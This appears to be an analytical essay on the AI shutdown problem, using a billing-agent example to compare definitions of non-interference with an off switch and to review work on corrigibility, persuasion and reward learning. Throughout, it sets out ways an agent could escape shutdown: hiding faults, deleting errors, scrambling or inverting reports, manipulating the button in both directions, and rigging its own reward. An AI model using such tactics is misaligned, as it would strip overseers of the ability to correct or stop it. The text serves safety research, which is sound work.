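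The paper itself raises the main objection. Vigilance and caution are both defined by *U*, the human's true utility function. Designers who could write *U* down could build an agent that maximises it, and would have much less need for an off switch. Corrigibility was also meant to protect people when designers get the agent's objective wrong, and an algorithm that needs the correct values as an input doesn't provide that protection.

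Carey and Everitt reply that the definition still shows what practical methods have to achieve. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the overseer, an agent could learn to describe the consequences of its plans, and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings could help detect lies. Designers could promote caution by favouring actions with small or reversible effects. None of this requires a full account of human values, but they expect that some existing methods will not ensure vigilance with probability 1. The billing firm could partly address the problem by naming the kinds of fault that always justify a stop and requiring the agent to report them, though the rule would not cover faults missing from the list.

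### What the three conditions let through

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown-instructable agent can still manipulate people, provided it also does enough good. It might cure cancer while manipulating the overseer into giving it more computing power. Letting it continue would still be better for her than stopping it, so a vigilant overseer would have no need to press the button. An agent might also manipulate her into being vigilant, for example by frightening her about risks it could have explained calmly.

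According to the paper, a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. The definition supports only a weaker claim. In the billing example, suppose that serious faults occur on 10% of evenings instead of 20%, and that the agent hides every one. Continuing is now worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 50) = 4 on average, so the supervisor is vigilant when she leaves the agent running. All three conditions hold. If the agent had reported the faults, she would have stopped it on those evenings and the firm would have averaged 9. The agent has avoided shutdown by withholding information, and it still meets the conditions because the gains on other evenings exceed the losses from the faults.

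Threats are handled better, because caution depends on what would happen after a stop. If the agent sincerely threatens to scramble the accounts, and doing so would leave the firm below the neutral level on average, caution rules out the policy. If the threat is a bluff that keeps her from stopping the agent when she should, the agent fails to ensure vigilance.

However, caution protects her only down to the neutral level. Suppose continuing is worth 2 and stopping is worth 5, so a vigilant supervisor presses the button. The agent then deletes some handover notes, which reduces the value of stopping to 1. Continuing is now the better choice, so the agent escapes shutdown. It has broken none of the three conditions, because stopping is still worth more than the neutral level of 0. Designers can narrow this gap by raising the neutral level, but then they have to specify how good a shutdown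 should be.

Without caution there is no such guaranteed minimum. An obedient and vigilant agent is non-obstructive even if it makes itself indispensable, as the electricity grid agent does when it lets the manual controls decay.

### When an agent gains by controlling what the human knows

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that an agent can have a reason to keep its overseer uninformed even when it shares her interests. They modify the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues so that the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. The agent can still act, switch itself off or wait for the human's decision, and both receive the same payoff.

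In one example, an agent helps a user delete files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the agent knows whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and +5 on version 2.0. If the agent always waits for her decision, her best response is to allow the action only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the agent runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to 7/4. This is the best policy for both of them, and it bypasses her off switch half the time even though she is perfectly rational.

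The agent has no such reason if the human already knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. It can then always wait without loss. But Garber and colleagues construct cases in which a partial remedy, either giving the human more information or letting the agent send a limited number of messages, makes the agent wait less often.

Another example is directly about control over the human's information. She sees the row of the table below, the agent sees the column, and each cell gives the value of acting. Switching off is worth 0, and the six cells are equally likely.

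| Human sees | Agent sees A | Agent sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

The human in this example decides by the average of her row and infers nothing from the agent having waited for her. She allows the action in row 1, where the average is +1, and stops it in rows 2 and 3, where the averages are −½ and −4. The agent's best response is to wait every time, and with these policies the two average 1/3.

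If she can instead tell only whether she is in row 3, she allows the action in rows 1 and 2, because together they average +¼. The agent waits when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, which removes the −3 and brings the average to 1/2. She is better off knowing less, because with fuller information she would have vetoed the good cell in row 2 along with the bad one. An agent that could choose what she sees would therefore have a reason to choose the less informative view.

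The blurred arrangement also meets all three of Carey and Everitt's conditions. The agent stops when she asks, stopping is worth 0, and she is right to allow the action in rows 1 and 2, given that the agent screens out column B. A ban on withholding relevant facts would forbid the blurring. The two versions of this view therefore differ on whether an agent may withhold relevant facts from its overseer for her own good. The ban fits better with the idea that the decision should be hers, but it leaves her worse off by 1/6 on average.

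*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) identifies related incentives in longer interactions. An assistant may interfere with what a human observes in order to communicate private information, learn her preferences from her reactions, or work around her irrational decisions. The incentive to probe her preferences disappears if she can tell the assistant what she wants. This is a reason to give the overseer and the agent a good way to communicate, although Garber and colleagues show that a narrow channel may not be enough. Their model also assumes that there is only one round and that paying attention places no burden on the human, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

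### How persuasive current models are

A rule against misleading influence matters more if an agent could change an overseer's mind. Two sets of experiments from 2026 are relevant to whether it could, but neither tested shutdown decisions.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, people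 could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI models raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, compared with 6.6 for professional fundraisers.

The advantage seems to come from the volume of information. The models wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had made things up.

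An overseer therefore cannot count on noticing when an agent misleads her. The results also make honest persuasion look less simple, since an agent could give her more true claims than she has time to weigh. Capping the length of its reports would help, although the length-limited model was still as persuasive as a coached debater.

Effects on opinion faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. This fading does little to reduce the risk here, because an agent needs to influence a shutdown decision only until the chance to press the button has passed.

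Persuasion had much less effect when the chatbot had to wait for a relevant conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service, let people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points, for the single conversation.

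The covert campaign had a weak effect partly because 40% of the people assigned to it never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. The billing agent would not have this problem, since it reports to its supervisor every evening on the matter she has to decide. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to her situation. They paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had covert instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The effect may be a different size for a supervisor responsible for a firm's accounts than for paid participants discussing social media. But the study gives no reason to think that the covertness of the persuasion would protect her.

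### What the view forbids the billing agent

The view keeps the ban on cutting the cable (A) and adds a ban on deleting the error from the report (B). The deletion gives the supervisor a false impression of the day, which is deception on Ellin's account. The standard of vigilance alone would not prohibit it, because the error is harmless, as the agent could truthfully have explained, and so she makes no mistake by leaving the agent running. But the agent has decided for her that the error doesn't matter. A rule that protects her decision therefore needs both the ban on deception and the standard of vigilance.

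The view permits the honest explanation (C) and the repair (D), even though both make the supervisor less likely to press the button. She still knows what she needs to know, and the accounts are in better order.

Silence about the second fault (E) is forbidden if the fault makes continuing worse than stopping. The 60% chance that she would press if the agent told her does not show that continuing is worse, because she might overreact to a trivial fault. Testing for vigilance does not catch every case either, because an agent that hides rare faults can pass on average. To forbid the silence whenever it leaves a harmful agent running, designers would have to compare her decision with the one she ought to make if she knew about the fault.

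The routine query (F) contains nothing false and conceals nothing from her. It would breach the standard of vigilance if it kept her from pressing the button when she should have, but tonight's known error is harmless. The agent may therefore send the query, even though this halves the chance that she presses the button.

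## The view that any effect on the chance of shutdown is interference

Designers who cannot agree on which influences are manipulative could forbid all of them. Let *a*₀ be the agent's ordinary conduct. The strictest rule allows another act *a* only if

P(*H* = 0 | do(*a*)) = P(*H* = 0 | do(*a*₀)) and

P(*S* = 0 | do(*a*), do(*H* = 0)) = P(*S* = 0 | do(*a*₀), do(*H* = 0)).

The first condition requires that the agent not change the probability that the supervisor presses the shutdown button. The second requires that a shutdown request remain just as likely to stop the agent. Cutting the billing agent's cable violates the second condition, and anything that changes the supervisor's mind about pressing the button violates the first.

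### The case for a fixed probability

The rule doesn't require designers to define manipulation. Neither condition refers to truth, intention or the overseer's welfare, so designers don't have to decide whether charm is manipulative, or whether an agent that sends its overseer more true statements than she can weigh has persuaded or overwhelmed her.

The strict rule also leaves no loophole for a capable agent to find, because it excludes every act that changes the probability of a press, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

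### What the rule does to the billing agent

The rule has a serious drawback. Besides cutting the cable (A) and deleting the error (B), it forbids the honest explanation (C), the repair (D) and the routine query (F), because all three make a press less likely. It permits only silence about the second fault (E), and it requires that silence because telling the supervisor would raise the probability of a press to 60%.

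Designers could allow small changes in the chance of shutdown, although small changes can add up. But the repair changes the probability by 18 percentage points and the deletion by 15, so any limit that allows the repair also allows the deletion.

The rule could instead apply to the agent's whole policy, so that one act may offset another. The agent could then fix the error and send the supervisor an alarming article about AI to bring the probability of shutdown back up to 20%. It would also have a reason to hide that it made the repair, since getting credit would reassure her. If the rule counted only button presses, the agent could comply most reliably by replacing her with a device that presses the button at random on 20% of evenings.

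### The rate of shutdown and the link with bad outcomes

A critic in the discussion of Thornley's theorems objected that the rate of shutdown is the wrong thing to preserve. The critic argued that a good agent should lower the rate, ideally to zero, by giving nobody a reason to press the button. People need to preserve the link between bad outcomes and shutdown. If an agent hid the button and everyone was unhappy with the result, they would want it to shut down for certain, and shutting it down at the old rate would not help.

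The earlier figures for the billing firm show that an agent can break the link between faults and shutdown without changing how often shutdown happens. Serious faults occur on 20% of days. Continuing is worth +10 on a sound day and −50 on a faulty one, and stopping is worth 0. Suppose the supervisor at first presses the button on exactly the faulty days. The agent then scrambles the reports she relies on, so that she presses it on a random 20% of days.

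| Over 100 days | Presses on the 20 faulty days | Presses on the 80 sound days | Average value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| She presses on exactly the faulty days | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| She presses at random | 4 | 16 | −1.6 |

The rate is 20% in both rows. In the first row, a press means there is certainly a fault. In the second, a fault is no more likely on a day when she presses than on any other day, so her decisions carry no information about the accounts. The firm would do better to switch the agent off for good.

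Now suppose the agent leaves the reports alone and prevents half the faults. The supervisor still presses the button on exactly the faulty days, so the shutdown rate falls to 10% and the firm's average rises to 9. A rule that requires the agent to keep the shutdown rate constant would forbid this improvement, even though it allows the agent to scramble the reports.

A better rule would separate the chance of a press given a serious fault from the chance of a press given no serious fault. Scrambling the reports moves the first from 100% to 20% and the second from 0% to 20%. Preventing faults changes neither, because it only changes how often serious faults occur. Honest explanations may raise the first and lower the second, since a supervisor who understands an error is less likely to stop the agent for a harmless one. The rule should therefore allow the agent to strengthen the link between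 serious faults and presses, but not to weaken it.

The link between request and shutdown needs the same treatment. When Biyani and colleagues sent genuine but unsigned requests on the command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol complied with all but 3.7% of them. It also stopped for 12 of the 32 requests planted in the data it read, which a tester who ranked models only by the first figure would miss. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model that complied with more than 90% of the genuine requests and stopped for fewer than 20% of the planted ones.

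The button should be pressed exactly when the agent is untrustworthy. The critic also concluded that anyone who can tell that this link is intact must already know what makes an agent trustworthy, and could build a trustworthy agent without a button. This conclusion counts against the link as well, and much the same objection applies to Carey and Everitt's definition of vigilance.

But the firm can protect the link without knowing in advance which days will be faulty. Facts about the accounts need to reach the supervisor by a route the agent doesn't control, such as a log the agent can't edit. The firm can test that route by planting faults of known severity and counting how many she catches. The test covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, but the firm still learns more from it than from a record of how often she presses.

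### Manipulation in both directions

The scrambling agent had no obvious motive, but John Wentworth describes an agent that does have one in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. This agent has a reason to touch the button because it cares how well things go when it carries on, even though it has no preference between being stopped and carrying on.

Suppose that over 100 evenings the billing agent expects 50 productive ones, each worth 100 to its objective, and 50 slow ones, each worth 40. The supervisor would press the shutdown button on 10 of each. The agent prevents the 10 presses on productive evenings and causes 10 extra presses on slow ones. She still presses on 20 evenings, but the agent now runs on 50 productive evenings and 30 slow ones instead of 40 of each. This raises the average value of the evenings on which it runs from 70 to 77.5 without changing the overall chance of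 shutdown.

One reader asked why it is bad to cause some unwanted presses of the shutdown button and prevent some wanted ones if the overall probability of a press stays the same. The answer in the discussion was that people have the button so that they can choose when to press it. Both actions take that choice away, and one doesn't make up for the other. Similarly, learning processes that researchers call unriggable fix the average result but not necessarily the individual results.

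Wentworth suggests that the agent should not cause switches between being stopped and carrying on, even if each outcome happens just as often. Applying the strict rule to each act separately would forbid such switches, since each act of manipulation changes the probability of shutdown that evening. But it would also forbid the agent to repair the billing error. Averaging over evenings allows the repair if something else offsets its effect on the chance of shutdown, but it also allows the two-way manipulation.

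### Where constancy makes sense

Thornley's reply to the critic is that nobody should want a constant press probability in every situation. The First Theorem concerns "shutdown-influencing states", in which the agent's act affects the press probability and nothing else. The agent has three options:

- *Leave* the button alone.
- Try to *prevent* a press, which makes one less likely.
- Try to *cause* a press, which makes one more likely.

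The agent then either shuts down or carries on. Its choice does not affect what happens after a press or what happens without one.

In the earlier arithmetic, an agent that values carrying on more than shutdown gains by preventing a press of the button, and one that values shutdown more gains by causing a press. Thornley reaches this result without giving the outcomes numerical values. Preventing a press, causing one and leaving the button alone are gambles on the same two outcomes at different odds. Given a few further conditions on its preferences, an agent will reliably choose to prevent or cause a press if it prefers one outcome, prefers better odds of getting it and doesn't mind manipulating the button as such.

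The remedy is an agent that lacks a preference among the three options. Since the options differ only in how they affect the button press, any preference among them is a preference about the press. But an agent without a preference could still pick "prevent" arbitrarily. In practice, manipulation usually takes some effort, and Thornley's own training proposal relies on this to make the agent prefer leaving the button alone.

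Pure shutdown-influencing states are also rare because, as Thornley grants, trying to cause or prevent a press usually uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its task, so the act changes the future in other ways too. The incentive to influence the press remains even so. Under the conditions of the Third Theorem, if an agent that discovers facts would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it would also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding tomorrow's 101.

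The incentive to manipulate therefore extends to ordinary situations, but the case for keeping the press probability constant does not, because most useful acts affect both the work and that probability. A commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* imagined an AI, run to make money, that persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. The stipend is the income its owner wanted, and it is also a reason never to switch the AI off. We can't tell from the press probability whether the AI has earned the money or bribed its owner.

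Near-pure cases do occur in the details of ordinary work. Suppose the billing agent can choose between two report layouts that are equally accurate, clear and quick to produce, but one makes a press less likely. The agent has no good reason to choose on that basis. Designers could generalise this into a narrower rule that when acts do the work equally well, the agent must not choose between them by their effect on the probability of a press. This rule would allow the repair, because the repair improves the accounts.

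The honest explanation is harder to accommodate because, like deleting the error, it leaves the accounts as they were and makes the supervisor less likely to press the button. To permit the explanation and forbid the deletion, designers would have to count keeping the supervisor well informed as part of the work. Thornley's definition makes a similar assumption. "Leave" is the option under which people have total control over the button, while the other two options challenge that control. An honest explanation arguably leaves the supervisor in control even though it changes what she is likely to do. The theorem assumes the distinction between leaving people in control and challenging their control, so it cannot replace an account of manipulation.

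An agent with no preference about how long it runs also gives up some performance. Thorstad discusses experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in a simple grid game. In one version, moving onto a button extends the game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent tends to press the button and collect more coins. A perfectly neutral agent plays the short game half the time, however many coins the long game offers. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a high "safety tax". The overseer might still accept the loss if she wants to decide for herself how long the agent runs.

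### Whether causing a shutdown is interference

The strict rule counts raising the chance that the shutdown button is pressed as interference, just like lowering it. Thornley also forbids the agent to try to cause a press. One reason is the old problem that an agent that values shutdown too highly behaves badly to bring it about. Another is that the overseer has decided to let the agent run, and the agent overrides that decision if it causes its own shutdown.

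Thorstad, who would drop this requirement, adds a step to Thornley's model in which people may ask the agent to shut down before it chooses what to do about the button. The request is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose continuing is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000 in a catastrophe, and shutdown is worth 0. An agent that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% expects about 9 from continuing. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 5%, it expects −40.5. It now prefers shutdown, so by the First Theorem it will try to get the button pressed. In this case that seems sensible, provided the agent takes the request as evidence and cares about the harm.

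The billing example contains a milder case. Reporting the second fault makes the supervisor more likely to press, but inventing a fault could have the same effect. Only the real fault gives her a valid reason to press, so a blanket ban on causing a press is too broad, and so is blanket permission. Benavoli and colleagues require that the agent never attempt to cause a shutdown when nobody wants one. This rules out inventing a fault. Whether it permits the report depends on whether "wants" covers what the supervisor would want if she knew about the fault.

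Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go much further and propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent keeps running only because something prevents it from shutting itself down. For example, its designers might lock the shutdown button in a safe protected by cryptographic codes and give the agent access once it completes certain tasks. If the agent learns to hack the codes, it opens the safe and shuts itself down instead of doing the tasks, so the goal acts as a tripwire for a dangerous ability. They also argue that shutdown is easier to define and reward in training than human flourishing.

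Such an agent has a strong incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. It might produce disturbing images when asked for cute animals, or use its hacking skills to frighten its operators. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure is safe, because the operators can stop the agent, correct its environment and try again. They also suggest a "slow shutdown" that first cuts the agent's computing power so far that it can't speed up the process, which makes misbehaving a less effective way to reach its goal than doing its work.

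The reply is convincing if the agent alarms people with disturbing images, but less so if its quickest way to alarm them is to do real damage. The reply also addresses safety more than human control over shutdown. If the billing agent can get itself stopped by frightening its supervisor, she will shut it down on the evenings when it frightens her, whether or not the accounts are faulty. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the agent may also resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal.

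Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the proposal by putting the agent inside two barriers. The inner barrier is weak enough that an agent with any worrying ability could get past it, and the shutdown button is just beyond it. The outer barrier is as strong as possible. The agent's primary goal is to shut down quickly and gracefully, and it helps people only if it fails at that. Conitzer warns that the agent might choose a destructive way of shutting down, create other AI systems first to make sure the shutdown succeeds, or delay while it makes preparations.

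Such a design is attractive because it depends less on the overseer. Conitzer points out that leaving shutdown to people works only if they can judge when it is needed and act on that judgement, and that they may be tempted to keep a useful system running. But the design offers no protection when the shutdown itself causes the harm. For example, an agent might try for years to reach its shutdown button and succeed only after people have come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival.

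## Learning processes that an agent cannot influence or rig

A rule that holds the press probability constant stops the billing agent from repairing errors, because repairs reassure the supervisor. Designers could instead leave the agent's actions unrestricted and change how it gets its objective. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their objective from people while already pursuing it. Such an agent may be able to steer its learning towards an objective that is easier to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that limit this. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if its result depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not change. It is *unriggable* if its expected result is the same whatever the agent does.

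*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, gives the example of an AI that should pursue one goal if a coin shows heads and another if it shows tails. Someone has tossed the coin, but the AI has not looked at it. If the AI looks, it learns which goal to pursue. If it turns the coin to heads and then looks, it has chosen its own goal. This difference between learning and steering is easy to miss because in both cases the AI started with even odds and updated on what it saw.

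### Histories, environments and reward functions

The paper's model runs for a fixed number of turns. On each turn the agent takes an action and receives an observation. The sequence of actions and observations is a history, *h*. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action after any history. An environment, μ, gives the probability of each observation after the history so far and the latest action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior probability for each possible environment and updates these probabilities as observations arrive.

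A reward function, *R*, gives every complete history a score. A learning process, ρ, gives every complete history a probability distribution over reward functions, written P(*R* | *h*, ρ). This definition is broad enough to cover even an agent that writes down whichever reward is easiest to earn and then pursues it.

The agent chooses the policy with the highest value:

value of π = Σ P(*h* | π) Σ P(*R* | *h*, ρ) *R*(*h*),

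where the first sum runs over complete histories and the second over reward functions. The history affects this value in two ways, because it determines both which reward function applies and what score that function gives. An agent can therefore do better by serving its reward function well or by ending up with one that is easier to serve.

In an uninfluenceable process, the environment settles the reward function, and the history is only evidence about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives each environment its own distribution over reward functions, such that for every complete history

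P(*R* | *h*, ρ) = Σ P(*R* | η, μ) P(μ | *h*),

where the sum runs over environments.

Unriggability is about averages. We can average reward functions in the same way as numbers, so that even odds on two of them give each history a score midway between the two. Let *e*(*h*) be the average reward function after the complete history *h*. The process is unriggable if, from any point *h*ₘ in the interaction, the sum

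Σ P(*h* | *h*ₘ, π) *e*(*h*)

is the same for every policy π.

### Advice from two parents

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, and the answer determines which career's reward function the child adopts. Success is easier in banking, so the banker reward is worth 10 and the doctor reward is worth 1. The same procedure can fall into any of three classes, depending on the child's prior.

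| What the child believes about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, with even odds on which career | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable and unriggable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

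If the parents agree, there is already a fact about which career is right, and the child can discover it by asking either of them. But if the child knows that they disagree and knows what each will say, the child learns nothing by asking and is really choosing a career when choosing whom to ask.

In the middle case, neither parent is more likely than the other to say "banker", so the child cannot make either result more likely. But no fact about the parents settles the result in advance. Suppose a rule η fixed the reward for each environment in advance, and consider the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child hears "banker" from the mother, this environment is still possible and the child is certain to adopt the banker reward, so η must assign the environment the banker reward. If the child instead hears "doctor" from the father, the same reasoning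 shows that η must assign it the doctor reward. η cannot assign both, so no such rule exists.

Every uninfluenceable process, on the other hand, is unriggable. To prove this, take the chance of ending up with a given reward function *R*, starting from *h*ₘ and following policy π, and substitute the definition of uninfluenceability:

Σₕ P(*h* | *h*ₘ, π) P(*R* | *h*, ρ)

= Σₕ P(*h* | *h*ₘ, π) Σ_μ P(*R* | η, μ) P(μ | *h*)

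= Σ_μ P(*R* | η, μ) Σₕ P(*h* | *h*ₘ, π) P(μ | *h*)

= Σ_μ P(*R* | η, μ) P(μ | *h*ₘ).

The last step relies on conservation of expected evidence, the principle that the average of what someone will believe later must equal what they believe now. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 30% cannot expect her estimate to be higher after checking a barometer, whichever barometer she chooses. Because the policy π does not appear in the last line, the chance of each reward function and the average reward function are the same under every policy.

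### The shutdown button as a learning process

The paper doesn't apply these definitions to shutdown buttons, but the application is straightforward. Treat a press as an observation that tells the agent which reward function to use. If the supervisor makes no request (*H* = 1), the agent uses a working reward, *R*₁. If she presses the button (*H* = 0), it uses a different reward, *R*₀, which favours stopping. Let *p* be the press probability under some policy. The average reward function is then

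(1 − *p*)*R*₁ + *pR*₀ = *R*₁ + *p*(*R*₀ − *R*₁).

Since *R*₀ and *R*₁ differ, this average is the same for every policy only if *p* is also the same for every policy. So a learning process in which a button selects between two fixed rewards is unriggable only if the agent cannot change the probability that the button is pressed.

The strict rule forbids the agent from changing the probability that the button is pressed, whereas unriggability requires that the agent be unable to change it. The billing agent's button fails the unriggability requirement, because the probability is 2% if the agent fixes the error and 60% if it reveals the second fault.

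The supervisor could make the button uninfluenceable by deciding each morning, before the agent starts work, whether to press it that day, and sealing the decision in an envelope. The agent could then discover her decision but not change it. However, she could no longer stop the agent in response to something it did that day, which is the main purpose of a shutdown button.

Unriggability is stricter than a constant average rate of presses over many evenings, because it must hold from every point in the history. Wentworth's agent keeps the average constant by preventing presses on productive evenings and causing as many on slow ones. But if the agent knows which kind of evening it is before it acts, the button is riggable, because the agent can lower the chance of a press from that point on when the evening is productive.

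### How an agent can invert an unriggable process

An agent that acts before it has this knowledge can still do harm. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it plays white but is rewarded if black wins, or the reverse.

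Each reward has a 50% chance whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent swaps the rewards and loses on purpose, even though the designers wanted it to try to win.

A shutdown button can fail in the same way. Suppose the billing has a serious fault on half of all days, and the supervisor presses the button whenever the report shows one. The agent sets up the report each morning, before it knows whether there will be a fault, and cannot change it later. It could make faulty days look sound and sound days look faulty, and the probability of a press would still be 50%.

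With the earlier values for continuing (+10 on a sound day, −50 on a faulty one), the firm averages 5 a day if the reports are honest. If the reports are inverted, it averages −25, because the agent runs only on faulty days. The agent might have a motive to invert them. If the fault sends every invoice twice and the working reward counts invoices sent, the agent gets more reward from running on a faulty day than on a sound one.

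In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Human Control*, suggested that unriggability resembles a zero average treatment effect, while uninfluenceability resembles a zero effect on each individual. A drug that cures some patients and harms equally many others to the same degree has no average effect, but it matters a great deal to each patient. Similarly, inverting the reports changes what happens every evening without changing the probability of a press.

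### When an unriggable process is almost uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse (Theorem 4). For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the agent the same probabilities of observations and the same average reward function after every complete history. The two processes therefore have the same optimal policies. The proof may require replacing the original set of environments with a larger one.

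For the child who considers all four combinations of answers equally likely, an equivalent uninfluenceable process assigns twice the banker reward if both parents would say "banker", twice the doctor reward if both would say "doctor", and zero if they would disagree. After hearing "banker" from either parent, the child considers double the banker reward and zero equally likely, so the average is the ordinary banker reward, as in the original process.

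The theorem doesn't make unriggable processes harmless, because it also applies to the chess player, which has just as much reason to swap its rewards under the equivalent process. That process relies on environments where the agent's choice before the toss affects how the coin lands. In one version of the family example, both parents write down their answers before the child chooses whom to ask, and the child then sees both answers. For this version, Armstrong and colleagues also have to add twelve impossible environments, where the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Designers should therefore check that the environments behind a claim of uninfluenceability could exist.

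*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) gives a practical reason to distrust processes that are only unriggable. The child who considers all four combinations of the parents' answers equally likely can't rig the result, but only because the two kinds of disagreement happen to be equally probable. If the child finds one parent's diary, those two probabilities will probably differ, and it will matter which parent the child asks. An uninfluenceable process stays unriggable after such discoveries. In the post's example, a ghost has decided on the child's career and will possess whichever parent the child asks. Finding the ghost's diary changes the answer the child expects, but equally for both parents.

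Suppose the billing agent could send its report to either of two supervisors, and each seemed 20% likely to press the shutdown button. The agent's choice of supervisor would not affect the probability of a press at first, but it would once the agent read an email suggesting that one was more lenient. An agent with access to a firm's correspondence is likely to come across such emails.

### What an agent will give up to choose its reward

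A worse problem with riggable processes is that an agent may choose an action that loses points under every reward function it could end up with. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. The child would then score 10 − 1 = 9 by asking the mother, which leads to the banker reward, and 1 by asking the father, which leads to the doctor reward. The child therefore asks the mother, although asking the father would have scored one point more under either reward function.

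Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never does it. An agent with a riggable process may not do it either, if its particular rewards give it no reason to. But their Theorem 7 shows that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling makes the optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling keeps the structure of the process and replaces its reward functions with others, in a way that preserves weighted averages.

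The proof constructs the replacement rewards. If a process is riggable, there is a point where two acts lead to different average reward functions. Suppose, to keep things simple, that deleting the billing error always leads to the working reward and leaving it in the report always leads to the shutdown reward. Now relabel the two rewards so that they give these scores:

| | Agent deletes the error | Agent leaves the error in |
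|---|---|---|
| Score under the relabelled working reward | 1 | 2 |
| Score under the relabelled shutdown reward | −1 | 0 |

Leaving the error in is better by one point in both rows. But the agent deletes it, because deleting it earns 1 point under the working reward, while leaving it in earns 0 under the shutdown reward. The theorem does not imply that real designers would choose such numbers, but it does mean that a designer who keeps a riggable process has to rely on the particular rewards to prevent this behaviour, and check again whenever the rewards change.

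### The reward that would have been written

Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by using a hypothetical question. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions to a new agent:

- Maximise the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour.
- Maximise the reward that someone would have written in this envelope in an hour if we had not turned you on.

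The agent cannot influence what was put in an envelope an hour ago. If the instruction refers to the envelope's future contents, the agent can write its own reward and put it inside. It can still do this under the hypothetical instruction, but it cannot learn from its own note what someone would have written otherwise.

To make this precise, choose a default policy π₀ and let each environment settle the reward function as follows:

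P(*R* | η, μ) = Σ P(*h* | π₀, μ) P(*R* | *h*, ρ).

The right-hand side applies the original learning process to the histories that the default policy would have produced. The agent's actual policy does not appear in it.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a version of the career example on a 4 × 3 grid. Collecting money earns 10 under the banker reward, collecting a stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor reward, and each move subtracts 0.1. The father stands close to the agent's starting square, and the mother stands further away. An agent that has asked neither parent considers the two rewards equally likely. The researchers trained the agents with Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will lead to, and ran it 1,000 times for each set-up.

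The standard agent adopts the reward named by the first parent it visits. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go straight to the mother, so it adopts whatever reward she would name. The researchers treated her answer as correct and scored both agents by it.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent | True reward | Counterfactual agent | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
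| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | Asks the mother and follows her answer | 5.0 |
| Both agree, with even odds on which career | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 |

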